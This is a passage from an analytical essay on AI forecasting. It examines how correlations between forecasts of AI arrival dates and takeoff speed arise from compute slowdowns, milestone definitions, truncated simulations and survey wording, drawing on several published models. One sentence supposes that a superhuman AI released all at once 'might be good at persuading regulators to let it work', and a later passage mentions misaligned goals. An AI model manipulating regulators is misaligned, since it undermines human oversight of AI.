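In the simpler model from Kwa's research note for METR, the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, after which the annual growth factor declines linearly to 1.25 in 2058. Kwa chose the growth factors after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's projection.

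The table below shows what these paths imply if AI does not help with research. It uses Kwa's growth equation with exponents of 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute and a β of 0.5, all within his ranges. It also assumes that software growth has fully adjusted to the growth of research effort. The last column assumes that each year's growth rate stays constant.

| Year | Compute growth | Growth in human researchers | Effective compute growth | Time to gain 4 OOMs |
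|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.6-fold | 2-fold | 13-fold | 3.6 years |
| 2030 | 2-fold | 1.1-fold | 5.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| 2040 | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.8 years |
| 2050 | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold | 2.6-fold | 9.7 years |

Software would take time to adjust, so the drop between 2026 and 2030 would be less abrupt than it appears here. AI's help would shorten all four takeoffs, but it cannot fully make up for the missing chips unless software can sustain its own acceleration.

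The slowdown depends on the calendar year, so parameters that would otherwise affect only the arrival date, such as the horizon required for an Automated Coder, also have a weak effect on takeoff. If a forecaster expected steady growth until 2060, their forecasts would lack this part of the correlation, even if all their other beliefs stayed the same.

How soon growth will slow is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the compute used in the largest ones would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. But Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project writes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model's projections date from December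 2025 and that he now expects more investment in AI than he did then.

The slowdown projected for 2030 hardly matters if AI arrives soon enough. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If they are right, most of the takeoff will be over before the slowdown begins.

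### Which effect is stronger

Even with the slowdown, a long wait adds a great deal of compute. On Kwa's path, the world's compute grows by about 3.8 OOMs between 2030 and 2045, nearly as much as in the missing-idea example. Kokotajlo's argument can therefore hold despite the slowdown, because the stock of chips can be enormous even while it grows slowly. A late takeoff is fast if developers can use the existing stock, but slow if they need it to grow.

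Suppose that takeoff lasts two years on average when AI arrives early. Suppose also that when AI arrives late, takeoff lasts four years if the delay was due to a lack of effective compute, and half a year if it was due to a missing idea. Takeoff is then longer on average after late arrivals than after early ones, unless more than 57% of late arrivals were delayed by a missing idea.

A long wait for AI is evidence that an idea is missing. Suppose that AI needs a new idea in 20 of 100 possible futures, and that more effective compute is enough in the other 80. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2040 in half of the 20 and a tenth of the 80, that leaves 10 futures of the first kind and 8 of the second, so the chance that an idea is missing has risen from 20% to 56%.

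With these invented numbers, the two effects almost cancel out on average, although takeoff would usually be either very fast or fairly slow. Kokotajlo's doubt therefore seems reasonable for arrivals in the 2040s or later. It is much weaker for a comparison between 2027 and 2030, because little extra compute can accumulate in three years and such a short delay is weak evidence about whether an idea is missing.

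### Automating chip research and production

The slowdown is based on the assumption that people will still be designing chips and building the factories. The AI Futures Model doesn't include any help from AI with either. Davidson's model includes automated hardware research, and takeoff in it starts early enough for that research to bring full automation forward too. If takeoff starts at the Automated Coder, most of the effect of automated hardware research comes after the arrival date.

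Improving hardware takes longer than improving software, so automating hardware work would do little to speed up a takeoff that lasts a few months, but it could greatly shorten a slow one. Suppose AI's help with chips starts adding 1 OOM a year to the growth of effective compute two years into takeoff. At the 2026 growth rate, the time to gain 4 OOMs falls from 3.6 years to 2.8. At the 2050 rate, it falls from 9.7 years to 4.2. Late takeoffs are still slower in this example, but the difference shrinks from about six years to less than a year and a half.

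The model's builders correct for the omission by adjusting its output. In December 2025, Lifland raised his probability of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Part of the adjustment accounts for a possible shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland attributes most of the increase in the three-year figure to hardware and the wider economy, which he thinks could still bring superintelligence in that time if improvements in research taste alone cannot sustain acceleration. Kokotajlo similarly moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

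Halstead thinks that including hardware automation would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he caps the length of many of his simulated takeoffs. Corrections like this don't depend on whether a takeoff begins in 2028 or 2045. But long takeoffs are more common when AI arrives late, so shortening them also weakens the model's correlation between arrival date and takeoff length.

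## Correlation created by how milestones are defined

A takeoff duration is the difference between two dates, one of which forecasters usually call the arrival date. This shared date can make timeline and takeoff forecasts correlate, positively or negatively, even if no real-world factor links them.

Suppose a forecaster expects partial automation in 2035, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a takeoff of 6 years, with a standard deviation of 3. The forecaster considers the two independent, so learning when takeoff starts would not change their view of how long it will last. If partial automation comes at *P* and takeoff lasts *D* years, full automation comes at *A* = *P* + *D*. The variance of *A* is 25 + 9 = 34, so its standard deviation is 5.8 years. Because *D* is part of *A* and independent of *P*, the covariance of *A* and *D* is the variance of *D*, or 9. Their correlation is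 9 / (5.8 × 3), or about 0.51.

In these simulated futures, the correlation between timeline and takeoff depends on which milestone the forecaster uses as the timeline. There is no correlation for partial automation, a correlation of 0.29 for a milestone halfway through takeoff, and a moderate correlation for full automation. As long as *P* and *D* are independent, the correlation between *A* and *D* equals the standard deviation of *D* divided by that of *A*. It would be 0.20 if the standard deviation of takeoff were 1 year, and 0.71 if it were 5 years.

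The correlation of 0.51 still correctly describes the forecaster's beliefs. Someone who learned that full automation had come 5.8 years late should guess that takeoff had lasted about a year and a half longer than average. But takeoff would be over by then. People preparing for takeoff will learn the date of partial automation first, and in this example that date doesn't help them predict how long takeoff will last.

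Using the start date can also create a correlation. A forecaster who estimates the date of full automation, *A*, by comparison with the human brain, and separately guesses the length of takeoff, *D*, may consider the two independent. The start date is then *P* = *A* − *D*, and with standard deviations of 5 years for *A* and 3 for *D*, the correlation between *P* and *D* is −0.51. Which of the two correlations is an artefact depends on the quantities the forecaster believes are unrelated.

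### Davidson's scatter plot

In Davidson's plot of his simulated futures, the horizontal axis shows the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and the vertical axis shows how many years earlier it could automate only 20% of them. The date of full automation therefore sets both the timeline and the end of takeoff, so part of any upward tilt in the plot comes from how the axes are defined.

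The corner of the plot that combines early full automation with a long takeoff must also be empty. If AI could not readily automate a fifth of tasks in 2023, a run that reaches full automation in 2030 must have a takeoff of less than 7 years, while a run that reaches it in 2060 can have a takeoff of up to 37 years.

How the milestones are defined probably explains only a small part of the correlation in Davidson's model. The middle 60% of his takeoff durations span 6.4 years, while the middle 60% of his arrival dates span almost 38. If start date and duration were independent, the correlation between duration and arrival date would be roughly the ratio of these spreads, or 0.17. His simulation with a lower compute requirement gives about 0.2. These figures are rough because both distributions have long tails, but a much stronger correlation would need a cause beyond the definitions, such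 as the slowdown in compute growth.

The choice of date also changes how strong the effect of a real mechanism appears. In the earlier example where the gap widened from 4 OOMs to 6 and the requirement for full automation stayed fixed, takeoff became two years longer because partial automation came four years earlier and full automation only two. Plotting takeoff length against the start date would therefore make the link between early arrival and slow takeoff look different than plotting it against the end date, although the equations are identical.

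### Leaving out runs that finish after 2100

Davidson calculates takeoff durations only from runs that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes between 10% and 20% of his runs. This is a problem because a run that starts late can meet the deadline only if its takeoff is short.

Suppose partial automation is equally likely to come in 2050, 2070 or 2090, and takeoff is equally likely to last 5 or 20 years. Of the six combinations, only a 20-year takeoff that starts in 2090 misses the deadline. Leaving it out lowers the average takeoff from 12.5 years to 11. The only remaining takeoff that starts in 2090 is short, so the correlation between start date and duration drops from zero to −0.33. The correlation between the date of full automation and duration drops from 0.42 to 0.17. The deadline therefore offsets some of the correlation created by the shared endpoint, and may also hide some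 real coupling.

The missing runs may also hide part of the effect of the compute requirement. If 15% of Davidson's runs are missing, and all of them would have had slower takeoffs than his median of 2.9 years, the median for all runs would be nearly 4 years. With the lower requirement, fewer than 10% of runs are missing, so the median would change much less. Easier automation may therefore shorten takeoff by more than the 14-month difference between his medians.

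Surveys that stop at 2100 have a similar problem with arrival dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. The unconditional median, the date by which experts consider AGI as likely as not, is closer to 2057. This is because an overall chance of 50% is five-eighths of 80%, which falls about halfway between the conditional median of 2050 and the conditional 75th percentile of 2065.

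### Starting the clock at arrival

The AI Futures Model measures takeoff from the arrival of the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so the arrival date is the start of takeoff instead of the end. If somebody dates the Automated Coder's arrival a year too late, the measured takeoff is a year too short, because the date of superintelligence doesn't change.

Such errors lower the correlation. If the true arrival date and duration are independent, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 years, errors with a standard deviation of 2 years produce a correlation of −0.21. If takeoff instead ended at arrival, as in Davidson's plot, the same errors would raise the correlation from 0.51 to 0.59.

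A simulation records when each run reaches each milestone, so this problem arises only when people supply the dates. They will probably disagree about the date of the Automated Coder, because its definition depends on a choice no company has to make between human engineers and AI.

Different definitions have the same effect as errors. The table shows a single invented forecast in which AI can automate 20% of tasks in 2026 and superintelligence arrives in 2032.

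| Milestone called the arrival | Date | Years since 20% automation | Years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2028 | 2 | 4 |
| Superhuman coder | 2029 | 3 | 3 |
| TED-AI (matches top experts) | 2031 | 5 | 1 |

Three people could agree on every date in this forecast but each choose a different row to define arrival. The person with the latest arrival would then have the fastest takeoff if they all measure takeoff from arrival to superintelligence, and the slowest if they all measure it from 20% automation to arrival. Arrival date and takeoff length are perfectly correlated in both cases, but only because the three people define arrival differently.

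Mixed definitions can also hide a real correlation. Suppose arrival and the time to superintelligence have a true correlation of 0.4, with standard deviations of 5 and 3 years. If differences in definition shift the forecasters' arrival dates by amounts with a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, the correlation disappears from their forecasts.

### Superhuman coder or Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has used both the superhuman coder and the Automated Coder as milestones. The superhuman coder is stricter because it has to far outpace a company's human coders, while an Automated Coder only has to replace them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the superhuman coder to compare its takeoff with the AI 2027 forecast, but Lifland gives probabilities for takeoffs of under one and three years starting from the Automated Coder. Even if nothing else differed, the takeoff from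 the Automated Coder would be longer.

The headline milestone changed again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues centred their forecast on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes later than the Automated Coder. Someone comparing this forecast with the one for the Automated Coder might think the remaining takeoff had become shorter, when part of it is now counted as coming before the arrival date.

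The model's settings can cause similar confusion. A user can raise the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, either because they think replacing programmers is harder or because they mean something stricter by "Automated Coder". A stricter definition should shorten takeoff, because it doesn't change the date of superintelligence. In the model, however, AI has a fixed level of research taste when the Automated Coder arrives, so a higher requirement delays superintelligence too. In the test run described earlier, which delayed the Automated Coder mainly by raising this requirement, takeoff still lasted over four years. The setting therefore represents a harder task correctly but gives the wrong takeoff length for a stricter definition.

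### AI research or the whole economy

Davidson gives separate takeoff forecasts for tasks in AI research and tasks in the whole economy. His median is 5 years for research and 3 for the economy. The research takeoff is longer because he expects research to be easier to automate, so AI automates the first fifth of it earlier, when AI still gives little help with further progress. By the time AI can automate a fifth of the economy, it may already do 40% or more of the research, so progress toward full automation of the economy is faster from the start.

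Someone who reports the research milestones will therefore give an earlier arrival and a slower takeoff than someone with identical views who reports the economic ones. In the earlier table, later arrivals went with slower takeoffs because every takeoff had the same starting point and ended at arrival. Here takeoffs still end at arrival, but the starting point changes too.

Kwa's model for METR forecasts the automation of AI research, while GATE forecasts the automation of labour tasks generally. If both results were plotted on one graph, the gap between them would reflect these different milestone definitions as well as any real disagreement.

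### The 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers

The wording of a milestone can shift forecasts of human-level AI by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

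An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked when automation would be feasible.

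Treating the two answers as milestones on one path gives the takeoff to superintelligence an absurd negative length when measured from the later milestone. According to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task. Counting from 2047, that means by 2077, almost four decades before the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation.

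The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the year at which it reached certain probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the group given fixed years and 17 years away in the other. Each respondent saw only one form throughout the survey, so if the form shifts all of a person's dates in the same direction, any two dated answers will correlate across respondents partly because of the wording. Anyone who surveyed both arrival and takeoff this way would have to calculate the correlation separately for each form.

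### What AI can do and what people do with it

Davidson's milestones describe what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone uses it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects about three years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If AI does what its developers intend, he expects its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Adoption may be slower because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers may resist being replaced, and people may be reluctant to hand over important decisions.

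But the order could reverse if a company kept its best AI for its own research until it had a superhuman system, then released it all at once. Such a system might also be good at persuading regulators to let it work. Davidson expects little difference between what AI can do and what it is used for within AI research, where fewer rules apply and companies have a strong incentive to use what they build.

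Mixing the two kinds of milestone can give meaningless durations. AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, but it might take years to add that much to the economy. Davidson thinks AI could become able to kill everyone before then. If so, a takeoff measured from the actual economic gain to the dangerous ability would again have a negative duration.

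Slow adoption can also produce a real link in the opposite direction. Suppose laws and habits prevent widespread use of AI before 2040, however capable it becomes. If AI can first do all cognitive work in 2028, the economic change comes 12 years later, but if it can first do so in 2038, the change comes only two years later. Early arrival then goes with slow economic change, even if it also goes with fast improvement in AI capabilities.

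### AGI soon, but slow change

Some people expect AGI within a few years, or think it already exists, but do not expect it to change the world quickly. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the Planned Obsolescence newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, attributes much of the current disagreement about AI risk to this combination of views. It also points out that people with the shortest timelines often mean a milder version of AGI, which makes takeoff look longer than it would if measured from a stricter definition.

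In an earlier post, Planned Obsolescence describes a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as AGI. One commentator argued that it met OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine profitably. Anyone who agrees with the commentator has to count all progress since Opus 4.5 as part of takeoff.

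Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Cotra proposes asking how many years' worth of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen each year once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff predict centuries' worth within months of the first "god-like AI", and those who expect a slow one still predict an unrecognisable world within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unconcerned about AI risk expect only a modest speed-up, or none. Because the question specifies very strong AI, a weak definition of AGI could not explain that answer.

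A shared definition of AGI might also reverse the apparent correlation. Suppose a sceptic dates AGI to 2026 and expects it to transform the world by 2060, while someone else dates AGI to 2029 and the transformation to 2032. Their takeoffs last 34 and 3 years, so the earlier arrival goes with the slower takeoff. If they then agree to count only AI that can do all of a scientist's intellectual work, the sceptic moves the arrival to 2040, which leaves a takeoff of 20 years, and the other forecaster changes nothing. The later arrival now goes with the slower takeoff. Their different definitions accounted for 14 of the 31 years between their takeoff forecasts, and the remaining 17 are a real disagreement.

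The real disagreement seems to be mostly about what happens outside AI companies. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI would not shock the economy because new technology takes decades to spread. People who aren't sceptics also expect modest growth. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and co-authors (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but expected the American economy to grow only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts. These respondents may expect people to adopt AI slowly, so their growth forecasts are weak evidence about how quickly its abilities will improve.

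### How to report the two forecasts

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by reporting a few more details:

1. **Name both ends of the takeoff.** State which tasks each milestone covers and whether it concerns ability or actual use. Helen Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with specific terms such as "fully automated AI R&D" or "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips.
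2. **Give the correlation of duration with both the start date and the end date.** If only one is available, a reader can calculate the other from the standard deviations. In the first example, a correlation of 0.51 with full automation, together with standard deviations of 5.8 and 3 years, implies zero correlation with partial automation.
3. **Say how many runs the results leave out.** It is better to select runs by when takeoff starts and follow them all for long enough. For example, a simulation that ends in 2100 can show every takeoff of up to 40 years among runs that start by 2060.
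4. **Keep different definitions apart.** Before comparing people who use different milestones, ask them all to date the same ones. If that is impossible, calculate a separate correlation for each definition.
5. **Calculate the duration within each run before taking the median.** Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2035 and superintelligence follows after 1, 10 or 1 years. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, which are six years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year.
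6. **Compare like with like.** According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers compared the project's old most likely year with the output of its new model at median settings, and some treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's views. Personal adjustments need separate labels too. In January 2026, Lifland's own median was a year and a half later than the model's for the Automated Coder but a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, so combining his arrival date with the model's takeoff would describe nobody's forecast.
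7. **Include a measure of speed that is not a difference between dates.** The AI Futures Model's *b*, the ratio of each doubling time of research uplift to the one before, is one option. Another is the growth rate of effective compute in a stated calendar year. Neither changes merely because a forecaster moves the arrival milestone.

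## Joint distributions in published models

A joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of arrival date and takeoff duration. Separate distributions for the two don't show which dates go with which durations. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and that the takeoff to superintelligence is equally likely to last one year or five. The forecaster could hold both beliefs and still think that an early arrival makes a short takeoff more likely, makes it less likely, or has no bearing on it.

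| How dates and durations pair up | Possible dates of superintelligence | Chance of superintelligence by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival always comes with fast takeoff | 2029, 2039 | 50% |
| Arrival and takeoff are unrelated | 2029, 2033, 2035, 2039 | 25% |
| Early arrival always comes with slow takeoff | 2033, 2035 | 0% |

Davidson published a joint distribution as a scatter plot. The published results of the AI Futures Model include a few percentages that describe part of its joint distribution. The other models give dates and durations separately, or only dates.

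### Davidson's simulation

The website that Epoch AI built for Davidson's model summarises 10,000 runs. The table gives dates in decimal years, so 2027.7 is September 2027.

| Percentile | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate all tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 years |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 years |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 years |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 years |
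| 90th | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 years |

Each column ranks the runs separately, so a row doesn't describe a single future. The columns together still suggest how takeoff length relates to start date. If the two were independent, adding randomly chosen durations to the start dates would reproduce the distribution of full automation dates. Under that assumption, a rough calculation that interpolates between the percentiles puts full automation about 3 years after partial automation at the 10th percentile and 6 to 9 years after it at the 80th. In Davidson's results, the gaps are 1.9 and 11.5 years. Takeoffs therefore seem to be shorter than average in runs that start early and longer in runs that start late.

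The evidence is stronger for early starts than for late ones. The durations exclude the 11% of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, many of which probably have long takeoffs. Including them would increase both distances in the random pairing, which would strengthen the result at the 10th percentile and weaken it at the 80th. The shared endpoint can't be the cause, because the comparison uses start dates.

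Some of this pattern comes from how the simulation draws its inputs. Takeoff lasts about five years when every input is at its best-guess value, but the simulation's median is three years. Davidson attributes the difference to two factors. Excluding combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap reduces the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to about 3.3, which shortens the median takeoff to about four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy removes another year.

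The exclusion rule mostly affects runs with low requirements, which also tend to reach full automation early, so it shortens early takeoffs more than late ones. The correlations Davidson imposed between the requirement, the gap and the growth of investment have a similar effect.

A second, "aggressive" set of runs differs only in the distribution of the full-automation requirement, whose median falls from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31. The median date of full automation is then late 2033, and about 28% of runs reach it before 2030, compared with just over 10% in the standard set. The median takeoff shortens to about 1.7 years. Between the two sets, the median arrival date moves about eight years earlier for each year by which the median takeoff shortens.

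Both sets are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating the inputs for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, but it doesn't give a matching takeoff distribution. Faster growth should shorten takeoff too, but a proper update would also have to revisit the exclusion rule, which assumes that AI can't already readily automate more than 1% of the economy. That limit was reasonable in early 2023 but may exclude the true value today.

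### The AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, *b* is the ratio of each doubling time of research uplift to the previous one when only research taste improves. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, *b* is below 1 in 38% of runs, and in those runs progress can accelerate through better taste alone. It is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Runs with *b* below 0.7 are at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 takeoff model with its median parameters.

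These percentages show how early arrival changes the chance of a low *b*. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the reverse, also shows how a low *b* changes the chance of early arrival:

P(2027 | *b* < 0.7) / P(2027) = P(*b* < 0.7 | 2027) / P(*b* < 0.7) = 35 / 17 ≈ 2.1

A run with *b* below 0.7 is thus about twice as likely as the average run to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. For illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs do so.

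| | Superhuman coder in 2027 | Superhuman coder in another year or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* below 0.7 | 35 | 135 | 170 |
| *b* of 0.7 or more | 65 | 765 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 is 21% for runs with a low *b* (35 out of 170) and 8% for the rest (65 out of 830). If more or fewer runs reached the milestone in 2027, both percentages would change, but the first would still be about 2.6 times the second.

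The link is substantial but far from tight. Most of the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027 have a *b* of 0.7 or higher, and in this example, about four-fifths of the runs with a lower *b* reach the milestone in some other year. Also, *b* doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts, because it leaves out new chips and further gains in coding, both of which speed up takeoff in the full model.

In 38% of runs of the same simulation, the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. These aren't necessarily the same runs as the 38% with a *b* below 1. A *b* of 0.98 produces too little acceleration to guarantee a one-year takeoff by itself, and a run with a *b* slightly above 1 may still be fast because the company keeps adding chips.

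The model's builders mention the 17% when they explain why their new takeoff forecast is slower than AI 2027's. But the older forecast assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, so it is fairer to compare it only with new runs that reach that milestone in 2027. In those runs, AI 2027's median value of *b* is at about the 35th percentile instead of the 17th. It would be at the 50th if the two models agreed, so about half of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a forecast for one early date with a forecast for all dates.

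### Where the link comes from

The modelers attribute the link between timeline and takeoff forecasts partly to parameters that strengthen automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and partly to the correlation they imposed between coding progress and research taste.

Only three inputs determine *b*: how quickly ideas get harder to find, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does. The rise from 17% to 35% must therefore come from these inputs or from others that the simulation draws jointly with them. The severity of the experiment compute shortage, for example, affects both arrival and takeoff, but it can't directly explain a difference in *b*.

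The rate at which ideas get harder to find is a parameter that plausibly matters both before and after the milestone. If the rate is low, the extra research that AI does before the superhuman coder adds more to software efficiency, so the milestone comes sooner. A low rate also reduces *b*.

Under the imposed correlation, a run that draws fast progress in coding also tends to draw fast improvement in taste. Faster coding progress makes the superhuman coder arrive earlier, and faster improvement in taste lowers *b*. Without the correlation, faster improvement in taste would slightly delay full coding automation.

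*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doesn't give the strength of the imposed correlation, and the published percentages aren't enough to work out its contribution. The builders could measure that contribution by drawing the coding and taste parameters independently and rerunning the simulation. If the 35% fell to 20%, for example, the imposed correlation would account for five-sixths of the rise from 17% to 35%.

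There are good reasons to expect some correlation. In his comments on the model, Kwa suggests that coding and research taste may be two ends of a single spectrum, running from small tasks to large ones. His own model for METR doesn't separate them, which amounts to assuming they always improve together. Kokotajlo thinks it reasonable to guess that taste will be improving significantly by the time AI agents make coding 10 to 100 times as fast. Halstead took the early results showing human-level taste on checkable tasks as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner.

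The forecasters' earlier work suggests that the correlation shouldn't be very strong. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack as a researcher. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack almost nothing, and a 55% chance that it would need new training environments, with or without more training compute. They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as learning from too little data or from results that are hard to check. In that case, fast progress in coding is weak evidence of how soon AI will develop good research taste.

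### AI 2027's separate simulations

AI 2027 simulates takeoff separately from timelines. The takeoff simulation starts in March 2027, the date used in the scenario, and assumes that training compute stops growing.

| Milestone | Research speed-up from AI | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) | none |
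| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | none | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The result describes takeoff for one arrival date. Combining it with Lifland and Jurkovic's timeline simulation would require an assumption about takeoffs that start in other years. The simplest is to use the same durations for every start year, since nothing in the takeoff simulation, including its constant compute and human workforce, depends on the calendar year. The superhuman coder's arrival date and the length of takeoff would then be uncorrelated in the combined distribution, but only because of this assumption.

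Simulating timelines and takeoff separately can also lose a real correlation between them. The factor by which a superhuman coder speeds up research affects both how much AI helps on the way to the milestone and how fast takeoff begins. A forecaster who thinks this factor could be anywhere from 3 to 10 would expect high values to bring both an earlier arrival and a faster takeoff. The simulations represent this belief only if each run uses the same value in both stages.

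The very wide interval for superintelligence also depends on the assumption that compute stays constant. If software progress stalls in a simulation run, nothing else drives AI progress, and superintelligence may not arrive this century. The AI Futures Model includes growing compute, which lets many such runs still reach superintelligence, so it assigns less probability to very slow takeoffs. It also assigns less to very fast ones, mainly because it estimates software acceleration differently.

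When Lifland and Kokotajlo stretch the AI 2027 scenario to match the real pace of progress, uncertainty about that pace makes arrival and takeoff perfectly correlated, as uncertainty about growth alone did in the small model. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised their estimate from about 65% of the scenario's pace to 75%, which shortens the stretched takeoff from 18 months to 16. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't fully accept the perfect correlation, since they also adjust for slower growth in compute and staff.

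### GATE and METR's simpler model

GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034 with its median parameters, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. GATE's documentation and website do not include a joint distribution of arrival dates and takeoff durations. The GATE sandbox produces only one date and one duration for each set of inputs.

Someone could build a joint distribution by drawing thousands of sets of inputs and solving GATE for each. Epoch AI warns that the model's optimisation can fail for some parameter values, so they would have to check the results carefully. A failed optimisation could shift both the date and the duration in the same run, creating a false correlation between them. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change a lot, but doing this for 10,000 runs would be laborious.

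Such an exercise might still produce few takeoffs as fast as some forecasters expect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the GATE paper, ran the "95th percentile scenario" on the model's website and found it much less aggressive than his own median takeoff.

Kwa's model for METR would be easier to use for this purpose. He reports only a timelines forecast, but he already draws random inputs and traces the automated share of AI research over time in each run, so he could record when that share passes 20% and 99%. One advantage over the AI Futures Model is that he draws the inputs independently, so any correlation between start date and duration would come from the equations and not from an imposed link.

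### Adjustments made after the simulation

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead explains how he adjusted the output of his AI Futures Model runs to account for what the model leaves out. He defines takeoff as the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, the milestone at which AI matches top experts at virtually everything.

To allow for automated chip research and production, Halstead gave every run a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months. The table shows the average effect on takeoffs of different lengths.

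| Takeoff in the model | Average after Halstead's limits |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 4 months |
| 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 years | 3.5 years |
| 8 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 years | 9.3 years |

The limits barely affect short takeoffs but more than halve the longest. In a model where late arrivals tend to have long takeoffs, this narrows the difference in takeoff length between early and late arrivals. The random choice of limit also adds some variation unrelated to the arrival date.

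Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he then reweighted the runs to reduce these figures to 60% and 80%, without changing the dates within any run. The table uses invented takeoff lengths and groups the runs into three periods, whereas Halstead used a full distribution.

| Automated Coder arrives | Share of runs | Halstead's probability | Weight of each run | Average takeoff |
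|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 2 years |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 3 years |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 | 5 years |

In this example, the average takeoff rises from 2.5 years to 2.8 because runs with late arrivals and long takeoffs now have more weight. The average takeoff for each arrival period doesn't change, so reweighting changes the overall takeoff forecast while preserving the model's link between arrival and takeoff.

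This method is right for someone who distrusts the model's dates but accepts what it implies about takeoff at each date, but not for someone whose reason for expecting a later arrival also affects takeoff. For example, Halstead lists poor judgement and misaligned goals in AI systems as problems that might delay the Automated Coder. If those problems persist, they could also slow research after that milestone, and the original takeoff would be too short for a run reinterpreted to include them.

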